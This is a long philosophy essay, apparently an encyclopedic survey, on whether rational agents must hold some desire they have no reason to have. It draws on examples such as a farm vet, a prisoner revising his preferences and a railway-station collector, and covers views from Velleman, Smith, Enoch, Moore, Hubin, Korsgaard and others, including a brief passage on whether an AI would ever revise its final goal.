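A woman wants to go on living in the village where she grew up, and she wants to work as a farm vet. On Monday she wonders whether she should still want to live in the village. She takes for granted that she wants to be a farm vet, and notices that there are farms all round the village, which is a reason to live there. On Tuesday she wonders whether she should still want to be a vet. This time she takes for granted that she wants to stay in the village, and notices that few other jobs would let her.

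| Day | The desire she examines | The desire she takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | *a*, to live in the village | *b*, to be a farm vet |
| Tuesday | *b*, to be a farm vet | *a*, to live in the village |

She took something for granted on both days, but there is nothing that she took for granted both times. Write T(t, d) for "deliberation t takes desire d for granted". Her case makes the first of these claims true and the second false:

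- In every deliberation, some desire goes unexamined: ∀t ∃d T(t, d)
- Some desire goes unexamined in every deliberation: ∃d ∀t T(t, d)

The order of the quantifiers matters here, as it does for the thesis and its stronger version. Even if deliberation cannot reach all of an agent's desires *at once*, it doesn't follow that there is some desire it can never reach. An agent with a hundred desires could examine each in light of the other ninety-nine and finish after a hundred deliberations.

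Someone might object that the woman relied on the same desire on both days, the desire to make a sensible decision. But on Wednesday she could examine that desire too, by asking whether caring about sensible decisions helps her to stay in the village and be a good vet. To show that the method must fail, a critic would have to find a desire that every deliberation relies on and that nobody can examine even while relying on it.

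A better objection is that passing these checks proves little. Two clocks that show the same time pass a check against each other, though both may be an hour slow. Value-based philosophers should take this objection seriously, because the woman's two desires could agree with each other and both be for things that aren't worth wanting. On a desire-based view, there is no independent standard of worth that both desires could fail to meet, but it is then less clear what she learns by comparing them.

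The result can also depend on where she starts. Suppose that instead of wanting to be a vet, she wants to play in an orchestra in a distant city. If she examines her attachment to the village first, she may decide to get over it because it would keep her from the orchestra. If she examines her musical ambition first, she may decide to give it up because it would take her away from the village. Either desire is open to criticism, but the one she happens to leave for later survives. She would do better to compare the two in a single deliberation, but she may learn only which is stronger unless she brings in something else she cares about.

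Examining a desire is different from having a reason for it. A small child who wants his mother has never examined the desire, but he probably has a reason for it. Hume's man could think every day about why he hates pain and, if Hume is right, never find a reason.

### Reasoning about final ends

The vet could criticise her desire for a means if she found that the means doesn't lead to what she wants. It is harder to see how deliberation could give anyone a reason to adopt or give up a final end, though there are several accounts of how it could.

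Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins both rejected the idea that deliberation is only about means. Wiggins pointed out that people often begin with a vague description of what they want, such as a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, and have to decide what would count as one. Henry Richardson made this into a general account of reasoning about final ends. To *specify* an end is to fill in details such as when, where and how, so that anyone who achieves the more definite end thereby achieves the original one. The patient might specify health as being able to walk to the shops and sleep through the night. Neither is merely a means to health, and she may want both for their own sake.

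Specification can also settle conflicts. If the patient wants both to look after her father and to keep her job, she might specify looking after him as visiting every evening. Richardson thinks one specification can be better than another because it makes a person's ends fit together better. This seems to be an accurate account of much ordinary thinking about what to want. But specification starts from a vaguer end and doesn't explain why anyone should have that end. It may occasionally give someone grounds to drop the end. Someone who has always wanted to be famous might work out what fame could consist of for her, find every version tiresome, and stop wanting it, but she would still be relying on her other likes and dislikes.

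David Schmidtz thinks some of our ends are to acquire other ends. He calls these "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery. A student who wants to settle on a career may satisfy that desire by coming to want to practise medicine for its own sake. Her new desire is underived, but she had a reason to acquire it. In another of Schmidtz's examples, which MacIntosh discusses, a person begins with a bare desire to stay alive. He gets bored with pursuing a single goal and becomes careless, which makes him easy prey, so he forms a desire to raise children. This keeps him alert, since he can't normally raise them unless he stays alive. But the new desire is distinct from his desire to survive, because he might one day give up his life to save his children.

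MacIntosh objects that a fully rational person who wanted above all to live would already have all the motivation he needed. Boredom and carelessness would make no sense in someone pursuing what he cares about most, so the example shows only how to make up for irrational tendencies. This seems too strict. As someone suggested to MacIntosh, boredom may be more like exhaustion, which isn't irrational. And the student choosing a career need not be bored or careless. Persson would object instead that the usefulness of wanting to raise children is a reason only to want to have this desire.

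Schmidtz's example also shows how a desire could later gain support. At first, the man has only his bare desire to live, and he uses it to justify acquiring the desire to raise children. Once he has children, he has a reason to want to live, because they need him. He can now examine his original desire, which he had not examined at the start, in light of a desire it led him to form.

Elijah Millgram argues that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn other facts. Someone might join a choir on a whim, enjoy it more than she expected, and conclude that singing with other people is worth doing. Millgram treats her pleasure as a sign that she has found something worthwhile, and thinks she can generalise from such signs to new cases. If this is right, she has reasoned her way to a new final end without deriving it from anything she wanted before.

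It is hard to show that this is reasoning. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the brain's reward system, which leads people to form new underived desires for things they find rewarding. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this can happen when someone tries an unfamiliar food, and it could presumably happen to the singer without her drawing any conclusion. Millgram's best evidence that she is learning something would be that she can correct her mistakes. For example, she might realise that she enjoyed the first rehearsal only because she had just had good news, and then stop treating her enjoyment as a sign that singing was worthwhile. A person can check any particular pleasure in this way, but only by trusting some of her other experiences.

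MacIntosh uses decision theory to say when a rational agent may change what it values. He assumes that its preferences are well-ordered, which requires among other things that if it prefers one outcome to a second and the second to a third, it also prefers the first to the third. Write E_P(Q) for how well an agent with preferences P should expect things to go, *by the standards of P*, if it comes to have preferences Q. His rules are then roughly as follows:

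- If E_P(P) is greater than E_P(Q) for every alternative Q, the agent must keep P.
- If E_P(Q) is greater than E_P(P) for some Q, the agent must revise its preferences.
- If changing would make no difference, the agent may do either.

In one of MacIntosh's examples, a prisoner wants only to spend less time in jail. Others will help him get a shorter sentence, but only if he comes to care more about keeping his agreements. Suppose he would serve five years if he stayed as he is and three if he changed. Measuring utility by years lost, E_P(P) is −5 and E_P(Q) is −3, so he should change. Once the others had helped him, he could shorten his sentence further by breaking his word, but by then he would no longer prefer to. MacIntosh calls the prisoner's original values "self-effacing" because by their own measure he would be wrong to keep them.

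Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine could have reason to revise its final goal. According to Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others argue that a rational agent will never change its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal and changing it would make achieving it less likely. (MacIntosh's prisoner is an exception.) Totschnig objects that an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world. A machine whose goal was to make paper clips, for example, might have to decide whether an object could still be a paper clip when there was no paper left. He also thinks that an agent with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need some value to justify them, and would abandon a goal it considered groundless. This assumes that believing a goal to be groundless could change what the machine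 wants. Nagel might allow that, but if Sinhababu's principle applied to the machine, the machine would also need a desire for its goals to be justified.

MacIntosh's rules allow an agent to examine all its preferences at once, because P is both what the agent is judging and the standard it uses. In one sense, deliberation can therefore reach all of an agent's desires at once. But the agent can't judge all of them by a standard independent of them unless, as value-based philosophers believe, facts about what is good provide one.

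But it is unclear whether this kind of examination can give the agent a reason for its preferences. MacIntosh considers the objection that once the prisoner has changed, the preference that justified the change no longer exists and can't justify anything. He replies that a value can justify itself while the person has it, provided having it helps to bring about its object. If he is right, the prisoner's new concern for keeping agreements supports itself because it makes him keep them. The forest's defender claimed the same kind of support for her desire, and Persson's objection to her applies here too.

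An agent with no preferences would have nothing to judge by, so it would have no reason to choose its first ones. MacIntosh says that it may acquire any it likes. But the thesis is about having desires rather than acquiring them, and once the agent had its first preferences, they might already support themselves. A preference would not support itself if having it made no difference to whether the agent got what it wanted. For example, under MacIntosh's third rule, the football fan who only watches on television may keep or drop his desire for a win, so that desire gives him no reason to have it. An agent that follows MacIntosh's rules may therefore have unsupported desires, but the rules do not imply that it must.

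## Is there a desire that anything must have in order to be an agent?

The regress of reasons is one way to argue that every rational agent must have a desire it has no reason to have. Another is to find a constitutive desire, one that anything must have to be an agent, and show that agents have no reason to have it. The most obvious candidate is the desire to do what one has reason to do.

### An argument from responding to reasons

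Suppose a doctor tells the patient that a new medicine would reduce the swelling in her knee. She now knows of a reason to take it, but if she doesn't care about doing what she has reason to do, this knowledge may have no effect on her. The doctor could add that she has a reason to care, but that is only one more reason, and it will have no effect on her either. It seems that she must already care if she is ever to respond to a reason. We can turn this into an argument for the thesis:

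1. Every rational agent can respond to reasons.
2. An agent can respond to a reason only if it already cares about doing what it has reason to do.
3. Caring about this is a desire.
4. So no agent could first acquire this desire by responding to a reason.
5. If an agent could not first acquire a desire by responding to a reason, it has no reason to have that desire.
6. So every rational agent has a desire that it has no reason to have.

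The argument doesn't assume that only desires give reasons, so philosophers who think reasons come from value can't dismiss it on the same grounds as the regress proof. If it succeeded, it would also show more than the thesis requires, because all agents would share one type of unsupported desire.

Step (1) is part of what "rational agent" means. Step (4) follows from (2) and (3), because an agent without the desire couldn't respond to any reason, including a reason to acquire it. The doubtful steps are (2), (3) and (5).

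### Does responding to reasons take an extra desire?

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this premise but still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles has to ask for another, and so on without end. The usual lesson is that accepting more premises can't replace drawing the conclusion. A person who reasons well is disposed to draw it, and this disposition isn't one of her premises.

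James Dreier described a practical counterpart of the Tortoise, an agent who wants an end but is unmoved to take the means. Suppose she is ill, wants to be well, and believes that a medicine would make her well, but this doesn't move her at all to take it. We might try giving her another desire, to take the means to her ends. Taking the medicine would satisfy this desire too, but that doesn't move her either. A third desire would fail in the same way. She lacks a disposition to go from wanting an end to taking the means, and without it her desires can't lead her to act.

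The same seems true of the concern in step (2). If the patient recognises a reason but isn't moved by it, a desire to do what she has reason to do will be one more desire she may fail to act on. Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, helps to explain why by distinguishing being moved by a desire from being guided by a reason, where a person acts because she grasps what justifies the action. A man who looks at his watch because he wants to know the time, and believes the watch will tell him, is moved by a desire. If he had been averse to knowing the time, the same belief would have led him to ignore his watch. An extra desire would give the patient another motive, but it wouldn't make her grasp of the justification any more effective.

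A defender of the argument might reply that, on the action-based theory, desires just are dispositions to act, so an agent disposed to do what it has reason to do thereby desires to do so. An example of Smith's suggests otherwise. In it, a man pinches himself whenever he believes he has most reason to do one thing but wants more to do something else. The pain changes what he wants most, and he then does what he believes he has most reason to do. He may pinch himself because he wants to be rational and believes pinching will make him so, or the pinch may be a reflex that his belief sets off. Smith counts both as self-control. But on the action-based theory, a man who wanted to be rational would be disposed to do *whatever* he believed would make him so, such as taking a cold shower if he learned that it worked better. The man with the reflex would go on pinching himself, so he lacks this desire,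 although he is as responsive to his reasons as the other man.

The means of self-control also vary. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith imagines resisting unhealthy food by picturing his mother's disappointed face. Extraterrestrials who grew up without mothers would need some other method, perhaps one we would find hard to understand. This variation makes it less likely that every agent's self-control depends on the same desire.

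Another response is that Dreier's agent could not exist. Finlay's *Motivation to the Means* answers Nagel and Korsgaard, but its argument also applies to Dreier. Nagel found it mysterious that thirst could lead someone to put a coin in a slot. He and Korsgaard argued that a desire for an end can't explain this without help from practical reason. Finlay asks what it is to be motivated towards an end. A father may want his children to be happy, but their being happy isn't something he can do, so his desire must motivate him towards making it the case that they are happy. To believe that something is a means to their happiness is, roughly, to believe that it would help make this the case. So if he wants the end, he already has some motivation towards what he believes to be the means.

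This motivation need not lead to any visible action. Finlay imagines Jason, who wants his brother's wife, Libby, but never flirts with her or tells anyone. When Jason considers a job abroad, the separation from Libby briefly counts against it in his mind, and he is disgusted with himself. Finlay thinks wanting something consists in this kind of mental activity, which in other cases leads to a plan and an action. If the patient leaves her medicine in the cupboard because she dislikes the taste, she may still want to be well. But if she isn't even faintly inclined to take it or look for another remedy, on Finlay's account she doesn't want to be well at that moment.

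Finlay's argument depends on the view that desire essentially involves motivation, and he does little to rule out other views. The argument also implies that nobody can be entirely unmoved by the means to their ends, which is surprising because many philosophers think that being unmoved by them is a serious kind of irrationality. Finlay accepts this implication, and says that someone who pursues the means is following the nature of her desire, not a norm of reason.

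Dreier and Finlay disagree about whether the unmoved agent is possible, but neither gives us grounds to think that an agent needs a further desire. If Dreier is right, the patient needs a disposition, and if Finlay is right, her desire to be well is enough. Finlay's account covers only reasons connected with something she already wants. A value-based philosopher will say that she can have other reasons too, and if he agrees with Nagel, he will add that recognising them can move her without any earlier desire. So the people most likely to accept steps (2) and (3) are those who think that reasons don't depend on desires but that motivation always does. Even they need not accept a single, general concern with reasons, because the patient might respond to one reason because she cares about her sister and to another because she cares about her own future.

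### Could there be a reason for this concern?

Suppose, though, that all agents do have a general desire to do what they have reason to do. Contrary to step (5), they might have a reason to have this desire even if no reason could have led them to acquire it. Nobody can talk a baby into learning to understand speech, since the baby would have to understand speech already. But there are excellent reasons for the child to understand it, and she can appreciate them when she is older. Similarly, an agent might find that there were good reasons for a concern it had always had.

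Some of these reasons would come from what the concern is for. On a value-based view, the patient has reason to do things because they are worth doing, and it is hard to see why she would have no reason to want to do them. On a desire-based view, doing what she has reason to do is how she gets her health and most of the other things she wants, so these desires support her concern as they support her desire for the medicine. There may be no reason for some of those other desires, but the regress proof would have to show this, since the argument from responding to reasons doesn't.

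The concern with reasons may also lack content. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, compares wanting to do whatever is supported by reasons *as such* to hunting for something described only as "the quarry", or playing a game whose only object is "winning". He calls such an object formal, because it amounts to whatever would count as success. A game also needs a substantive object, such as trapping the opponent's king, or nothing would count as winning it. Practical reasoning likewise needs a substantive aim before anything can count as doing it well. Velleman therefore thinks that if some aim makes a being an agent, it must be more definite than a concern with reasons.

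### The aim of conscious control

Philosophers have traditionally said that every action aims at something good. Velleman objects that if "good" just means whatever the agent is aiming at, no particular aim makes someone an agent. If it means something more definite, the claim seems false, because Satan in *Paradise Lost* resolves to pursue evil and is certainly an agent. Velleman complained in 1992 that philosophers had described only earnest agents and left out those who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk."

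Velleman's own proposal begins with belief. People regard something as true when they believe it, but also when they assume it for the sake of argument or imagine it for fun. He thinks belief differs in its aim, because to believe something is to regard it as true in an attempt to get the truth right. Someone with no inclination towards the truth about a topic therefore has no beliefs about it, rather than irrational ones. Evidence is a reason for anyone who does form beliefs about the topic, whatever else they want.

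Velleman looks for a similar aim in action. If a child knocks a glass off the table, your hand may shoot out and catch it before you realise it is falling. If an older child picks up the glass and calls "Here, catch!", you may make the same movement intentionally. Velleman says the second catch is a full action because you consciously control it. Having a goal can't be the difference, since both movements are directed at saving the glass.

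Velleman explains this control as a kind of knowledge that comes before the movement. When you catch the glass by reflex, you move and then notice that you have moved. When you catch it intentionally, you first accept that you are going to reach out, and this helps to make you do so. You have an inclination to be in conscious control of your next move, and it holds you back until you have accepted that you will make it. Reaching out will then put you in control, so the inclination adds its force to your desire to save the glass. Taking control can't itself be a full action, since you would then have to take control of that too, and so on for ever. Velleman identifies the inclination with an aim of autonomy, and suggests that considerations count as reasons for acting because of their relevance to that aim. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he developed the related idea that agents want to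 understand what they are doing, and so tend to do what makes sense to them.

Bernard Williams objected that a person can be in conscious control while trying *not* to be, for example if she wants her instincts to take over and they won't. Velleman answers that she still aims at control, and also aims to give it up. He makes a similar point about someone who tries to lose at chess because his opponent is a sensitive eight-year-old. To lose, he has to keep playing, which involves pursuing the object of the game half-heartedly. If he just pushed the pieces around, he would no longer be playing.

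Even if Velleman is right that agents can't lack this aim, it may not be a desire in the sense that matters for the thesis. He denies that it is one of the agent's ends, because only something that is already an agent can have ends. He also allows that such aims can belong to the mechanisms that regulate a person's thought and behaviour, even if she has no motive of her own to pursue them. If conscious control is only an aim of the patient's mechanisms, *she* doesn't want it, so it can't be her unsupported desire.

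If she wants to be in conscious control, she seems to have a reason to want it. Conscious control lets her compare treatments and keep appointments, and without it she would have only her reflexes. She would also have a strong reason to refuse a drug that took it away. A critic could say, as with the runner, that this gives her a reason to want control as a means but not for its own sake. But Velleman's account doesn't imply that she has no further reason. A value-based philosopher might well think that directing one's own life is worth wanting for its own sake.

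### The desires of an ideal agent

Smith looks for desires that belong to *good* agents. In the lecture on acting morally, Smith lists several ways an agent can go wrong. Even a fish goes wrong when it swims to a place where there only seems to be food. People can also ignore evidence, pursue a weaker desire at the expense of a stronger one, or fail to use the self-control they have. None of these faults is a matter of having the wrong intrinsic desires, and Smith thinks a rational agent may want a certain flavour of ice cream for its own sake or not want it at all. So if every rational agent ought to have some particular intrinsic desire, some further standard must require it.

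In *The Moral Problem*, the further standard was convergence. Something was desirable only if all possible agents would want it for its own sake once their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. In the 2024 paper, Smith uses two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon), to illustrate the problem with this standard. Both are excellent reasoners, and each takes the other's arguments into account. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, while Shcanlon's are based on a theory of moral contracts. If ideal reasoners must converge, at least one of these two isn't ideal, presumably because of a bad premise. But to identify the bad premise, Smith would already have to know what is desirable, which is what convergence was supposed to explain. In the book, he blamed such disagreements on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he now admits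 that he failed to say what these were without assuming which conclusions were correct.

Smith's new argument begins with what agents are. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he says that some kinds of thing have their own standard of goodness. For example, a good parasite succeeds in feeding on its host in a way that harms the host. Agents act on their desires and their beliefs about how to satisfy them, so a good agent succeeds in getting what it wants in this way. Smith counts sharks and magpies as agents, but he says that only beings that can understand criticism have normative reasons. An *ideal* agent robustly does what it has most reason to do, meaning that it would still have done so if things had been somewhat different.

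An agent's earlier self may spoil its later plans, and other agents may get in its way. Smith argues that an ideal agent therefore has two strong intrinsic desires. It wants everyone to have the capacities to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and it wants not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities, unless that use would itself interfere with someone. If lacking either desire leaves agents open to criticism, those who find they lack it can use self-control to act as if they had it, which makes them less likely to obstruct their own later selves or one another.

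Smith doesn't claim to have shown that this is the best account of an ideal agent. An agent that lived alone, or could overpower everyone else, might also succeed reliably without wanting to help anybody. Smith objects that its success would be fragile, because the agent might have had neighbours or been weaker. But his own ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, which is also lucky. Its neighbours' self-control gives it some protection if they become less than ideal, but a neighbour who lost both the desires and the self-control would still be dangerous.

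A defender of the thesis needs a desire that agents can't lack and have no reason to have. Smith's desires don't meet the first condition, because a rational agent can lack them and be open to criticism for it. They also seem to come with reasons. On Smith's view, what is desirable for an agent is what its ideal counterpart would want for it, and considerations that show something to be desirable are reasons to want it. So everyone has a reason to want others to have these capacities, including people who don't want this.

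### Why be an agent?

It isn't clear why the standard for good agents should matter to anyone. A tapeworm may be an excellent parasite, but this gives nobody a reason to admire it or become more like it. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, uses "constitutivism" for views that try to ground norms in the aims, motives or standards that are constitutive of action and agency. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, had imagined someone who accepts a constitutivist's whole account of agency and is unmoved by it. She grants that perhaps nobody can be an agent without a certain aim, but asks why she should be an agent. She would be just as happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but doesn't have the aim. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how to play chess, but they don't give you a reason to play it instead of a similar game with slightly different rules. Enoch concludes that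 a constitutive aim can't be the source of all reasons, because we would first need a reason to be agents.

A common reply is that agency is inescapable. People can give up chess, but anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one. This does show something odd about the question, but being unable to stop doing something is different from having a reason to do it. A man who can't stop worrying about his health may still have no reason to worry.

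Some constitutivists give other answers. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have overestimated the objection because they have misunderstood where agency's constitutive norm gets its authority. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if there were no reason to be an agent. People who accept the thesis similarly think that a desire can give someone reasons even if she has no reason to have it. If both views are right, a constitutive desire could be unsupported and still give an agent other reasons.

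But this is only a possibility. Enoch demands a reason to be an agent, but that doesn't show there isn't one. The patient could answer that if she weren't an agent, she couldn't choose a treatment or look after her father. A shmagent might be able to do something very similar, in which case the patient may have no reason to *prefer* being an agent. Still, like the student choosing between philosophy and medicine, she could have a reason to want to be one.

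### From "we must want it" to "we have reason to want it"

A. W. Moore, in *Conative Transcendental Arguments and the Question Whether There Can Be External Reasons*, examines arguments that try to get from a desire we can't lack to the conclusion that its object is desirable. ("Conative" means having to do with desire.) By "desirable" he means that we are right to desire it. Such arguments have this form:

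1. *p*.
2. It would not be possible that *p* if we did not desire that *q*.
3. So we must desire that *q*.
4. So it is desirable that *q*.

One of Moore's examples comes from Bernard Williams, with "we are rational agents" for *p* and "we are free" for *q*. Williams argued that rational agents must want to be free, but he didn't conclude that freedom is desirable. Another comes from Korsgaard, who argues that we can't act rationally without valuing our own humanity, because it is the source of our reasons. Moore notes that she recognises the question of whether our having to value something makes it valuable.

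The last step is the weakest. Moore compares it with John Stuart Mill's argument that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it. "Visible" means that people *can* see a thing, whereas "desirable" seems to mean that they are right to want it. Moore thinks the last step looks more reasonable if we couldn't consider the argument without having the desire. But someone who considers the argument can still wonder whether it is good that we are able to. Perhaps we would all be better off if we couldn't think about such things. If so, we may also be better off without a desire that comes with that ability.

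Moore concludes that these arguments need an extra premise, that it is desirable that *p*. In Williams's example, we would have to add that it is desirable that we are rational agents. This is close to the reason that Enoch demanded, and the fact that agents must want to be free doesn't supply it. Moore doesn't claim that the argument succeeds even with the extra premise, and he remains agnostic about all five of his examples.

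He also doubts that such arguments could ever help anyone decide what to do. They can't give us the desire, because if they are sound we already have it. They also can't show that we should act on it, because the desires we can't avoid may conflict. If each of us couldn't help wanting to be happier than everyone else, the argument would support every person's desire to be the happiest, but at most one of those desires could be satisfied.

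Moore thinks the arguments may have a different use. Williams and his opponents disagree about whether people can have reasons that don't depend on their desires. If there is a desire that nobody could lack, it is pointless to ask whether we would still have the reasons associated with it if we lacked it. But this concerns the reasons the desire might give us to do other things. The thesis is about whether we have any reason to have the desire, and that question remains even if nobody could lack it.

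The inference also fails in the opposite direction, since agents may have good reason to have a desire that they can't lack. Suppose Williams is right that every rational agent must want to be free. The patient wants to walk to the pharmacy, so she has a reason to want nobody to lock her in. Anyone who wants to do anything has a similar reason to want to be free to do it.

To establish the thesis in this way, its defender would need to identify a desire that every agent must have but has no reason to have. Moore mentions the possibility that people cannot act without deceiving themselves. If they also had to *want* to be deceived, and had no reason to want it, every human agent would have a desire of this kind. But this would be a fact about human psychology, and a rational agent with a different psychology might be able to act without deceiving itself.

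## What can reason say for or against a desire held for no reason?

Suppose that the thesis is true, and that a retired teacher has a desire he has no reason to have. He wants to stand on the platform of every railway station in the country. He doesn't enjoy the journeys or hope to impress anyone, and nothing else counts in favour of wanting this. (Anyone who doubts that a person could want this can substitute another desire that people have no reason to have.) Does his desire give him a reason to set his alarm for an early train? And if his daughter thinks he should drop the project, can she point to anything except the lack of a reason for the desire?

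### Do means get their reasons from ends?

To reach a remote station on Sunday, the teacher has to get up at five. Any reason he has to get up then seems to come from his reason for wanting to visit the station. Write r(E) for the strength of someone's reason for an end, and p for the probability that a certain means will bring the end about, assuming that nothing else will. On a simple model, the strength of the reason to take the means is:

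- r(M) = p × r(E)

If getting up at five gives the teacher a 70% chance of reaching the station, his reason to get up is 0.7 times as strong as his reason for the end. But he has no reason for the end, so r(E) is zero, and 0.7 × 0 is also zero. He therefore has no reason to get up or to set the alarm. If he has spent years studying timetables and buying tickets, he had no reason to do that either.

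The model combines two claims:

- *Transmission*: someone who has a reason for an end has a reason to take the means to it.
- *Restriction*: someone who has no reason for an end gets no reason from it to take the means.

Transmission is fairly uncontroversial. Spielthenner (2016), in *Justifying Practical Reasons*, quotes Hubin as saying that everyone should admit it. But it needs some care when one means serves another. Suppose the patient wants money only to pay for treatment on her knee. Carrying bricks would earn her money but ruin the knee. She has a reason to get money but none to get it by carrying bricks, so we have to measure p against her final end, not the money.

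The dispute is about Restriction. Anyone who accepts the thesis because of the regress proof must either reject Restriction or conclude that nobody has a reason to do anything. But someone might accept the thesis only because she thinks every agent must have a few odd whims. She could accept Restriction too, and would only have to deny that agents have reasons to take the means to satisfying those whims.

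Spielthenner argues for Restriction with the example of a climber who believes that the eastern route up a mountain leads to the peak and the southern route to a glacial lake. She prefers the peak. Many philosophers would conclude that she has some reason to take the eastern route. Spielthenner thinks she also needs a reason for her belief about the routes, a reason for preferring the peak, and grounds for thinking that this belief and this preference support taking the eastern route.

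He uses "reason" to mean something that would justify the action from the agent's point of view. On his account, people who could not have known that cigarettes cause cancer had no justifying reason not to smoke, even though smoking was killing them. This makes his demand plausible for beliefs. A climber who picks the eastern route on a groundless hunch is in no better position than one who tosses a coin. It is less obvious that a climber who knows the routes and simply prefers peaks has a similar problem.

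Spielthenner describes an agent who knows that, as soon as he takes steps towards what he prefers, he will come to prefer the alternative. This agent has no reason to pursue what he now prefers, so Spielthenner concludes that a preference can't justify an action by itself. But another preference, the one the agent is about to have, is what counts against acting here. The example suggests that a future preference can defeat a present one, not that either needs a reason.

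If every preference needs a reason, and that reason always includes another preference, a regress begins. Spielthenner replies that his principle states only *sufficient* conditions for having a justifying reason, so it doesn't follow that someone who fails to meet them has none. This stops the regress but means giving up Restriction, because the teacher may then have a reason to set his alarm after all.

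Spielthenner also observes that people normally stop asking for reasons once they reach common ground. If Jones wants to exercise to prevent a stroke, and Smith accepts preventing a stroke as a reason, Smith can't consistently deny that Jones has a reason to exercise. Spielthenner borrows Karl Popper's image of piles driven into a swamp just deep enough to carry a building. This describes such conversations well, but common ground depends on who is talking. The teacher could justify his early start to another collector of stations but not to his daughter, and we would still want to know which of them was right.

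Hubin approaches the question from the other side, asking whether any underived desire could be "rationally impotent", meaning that satisfying it would do nothing to make an action rational. He thinks that no desire it is logically possible to satisfy is impotent in this sense. He points to the way people give advice. Suppose a friend who only wants to make money on the stock market plans to invest in a company called Megamotors, and you know that its shares are about to crash. You should tell her to put her money elsewhere. In doing so you correct her beliefs but take what she wants as given, and Hubin says that rational advice is typically like this. By the same standard, a railway clerk could rightly tell the teacher that he ought to catch the early train. (The standard also explains why Hubin sets aside desires that nobody could satisfy. If a mathematician wants to prove a theorem that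 has no proof, there are no means to recommend.)

However, the clerk's advice may be only conditional. A chemist could tell a poisoner which dose would be lethal without thinking that the poisoner had any reason to give it. Hubin would say that the poisoner does have a reason, but that there are much better reasons against giving the dose. His opponents deny that the poisoner has any reason to give it, so the practice of giving advice doesn't settle the matter. Hubin doesn't claim to have proved his view, but he thinks it is plausible enough at the outset that critics must produce a theory on which some underived desires give no reasons. He examines three such theories and rejects them. He also concedes in a note that fleeting desires, unsupported by anything the person values, may not give reasons. This concession doesn't cover the teacher's desire, which isn't fleeting.

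### Korsgaard's challenge

Spielthenner cites Christine Korsgaard as another philosopher who thinks that reasons for action require a justification for the end. Korsgaard also has a challenge that goes deeper, because it concerns the principle that people have reason to take the means to their ends at all. Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, sets it out. Some philosophers, whom Korsgaard calls dogmatic rationalists, treat this instrumental principle as a fact that people discover and then apply when they act. Korsgaard asks why anyone should care about this fact. Suppose the rationalist answers as follows:

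1. Everyone has the end of taking the means to her ends.
2. People have reason to do what promotes their ends.
3. So everyone has reason to take the means to her ends.

Step (2) is the instrumental principle, so nobody who doubted the principle would accept the argument. Changing the end in step (1) to acting well, or to doing what reasons support, doesn't help, because the rationalist still needs step (2) to get from that end to a reason.

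Tanyi argues that the same challenge applies to philosophers who think that being a reason is a natural property, such as helping to explain why an action would promote something the agent wants. If someone told the teacher that setting his alarm has this property, he could still ask why that should matter to him. But he could ask the same question if there were excellent reasons for his end. Korsgaard's challenge therefore threatens the reasons that come from supported desires as much as those that come from unsupported ones, so it gives no special support to Restriction.

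According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Korsgaard later came to see the instrumental principle as one aspect of a categorical requirement, which applies to agents whatever they want. She also describes an agent who "backs up" from her desires to consider whether to act on them. Critics object that this places desires outside practical reason, where they could have no bearing on what to do. *The Kantian's Desire* (2025) suggests that a desire can originate outside reason and that reason can then confer importance on it in deliberation. On a view like this, the teacher's desire would give him no reason until he had reflected and taken it up as something to act on. Even then, he might have a reason to visit stations without having a reason to want to.

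Tanyi also considers Peter Railton's reply to challenges like Korsgaard's. Railton points out that people rely on their senses and memories without first judging them reliable, which he calls default trust. He thinks desires involve it too, because to want something is partly to expect, without judgement, that it is desirable. Someone who acts on such an expectation doesn't apply a principle, so she has no principle to justify. Tanyi objects, drawing on Scanlon, that even automatic behaviour depends on standing judgements about what would be a bad ground for acting, and that these judgements need justification too.

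Default trust is of limited use to the teacher in any case. Someone who learns that her watch has stopped should no longer rely on it. Similarly, if wanting something involves expecting it to be desirable, the teacher should stop relying on his desire when he learns that nothing counts in favour of what he wants. Railton's reply might defend people who haven't discovered that one of their desires is unsupported, but it doesn't obviously defend those who have.

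### Innocent until proven guilty

Kriegel proposes a stronger kind of default, modeled on Gilbert Harman's theory of justified belief. Foundationalists think that a belief is justified only if it belongs to a special class of basic beliefs or rests on them. Coherentists think it has to fit with the person's other beliefs. Harman rejected the shared assumption that beliefs have to pass a test, and held that people are justified in believing what they already believe unless they have some special reason to stop. One attraction of this view is that people can be justified in believing in an external world without first proving that there is one.

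Kriegel suggests that desires are likewise justified, at least at first sight, simply because they are desires. This need not contradict the thesis, because he stipulates that a "justified" desire is one that constitutes a reason for *action*. He allows that desires in themselves may be brute psychological events, neither justified nor unjustified in the usual sense. So he could agree that there is no reason for the teacher's desire and still call it justified, because it gives the teacher a reason to go to the station.

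His homely example is someone who feels like scratching her ear. Arbitrary as this is, it seems to make scratching reasonable. His main argument is more ambitious:

1. We are justified in wanting not to commit genocide.
2. We would not be justified if desires had to pass a test first.
3. So desires do not have to pass a test.

Kriegel supports step (2) by pointing out that philosophers have had difficulty saying what makes any action justified. Value-based philosophers will reply that this shows only that they haven't finished their work. Step (1) also has a problem. Given what Kriegel means by "justified", it amounts to the claim that wanting not to commit genocide gives us a reason not to commit it. Most people are sure instead that there is a reason not to commit genocide whether or not anybody wants to refrain.

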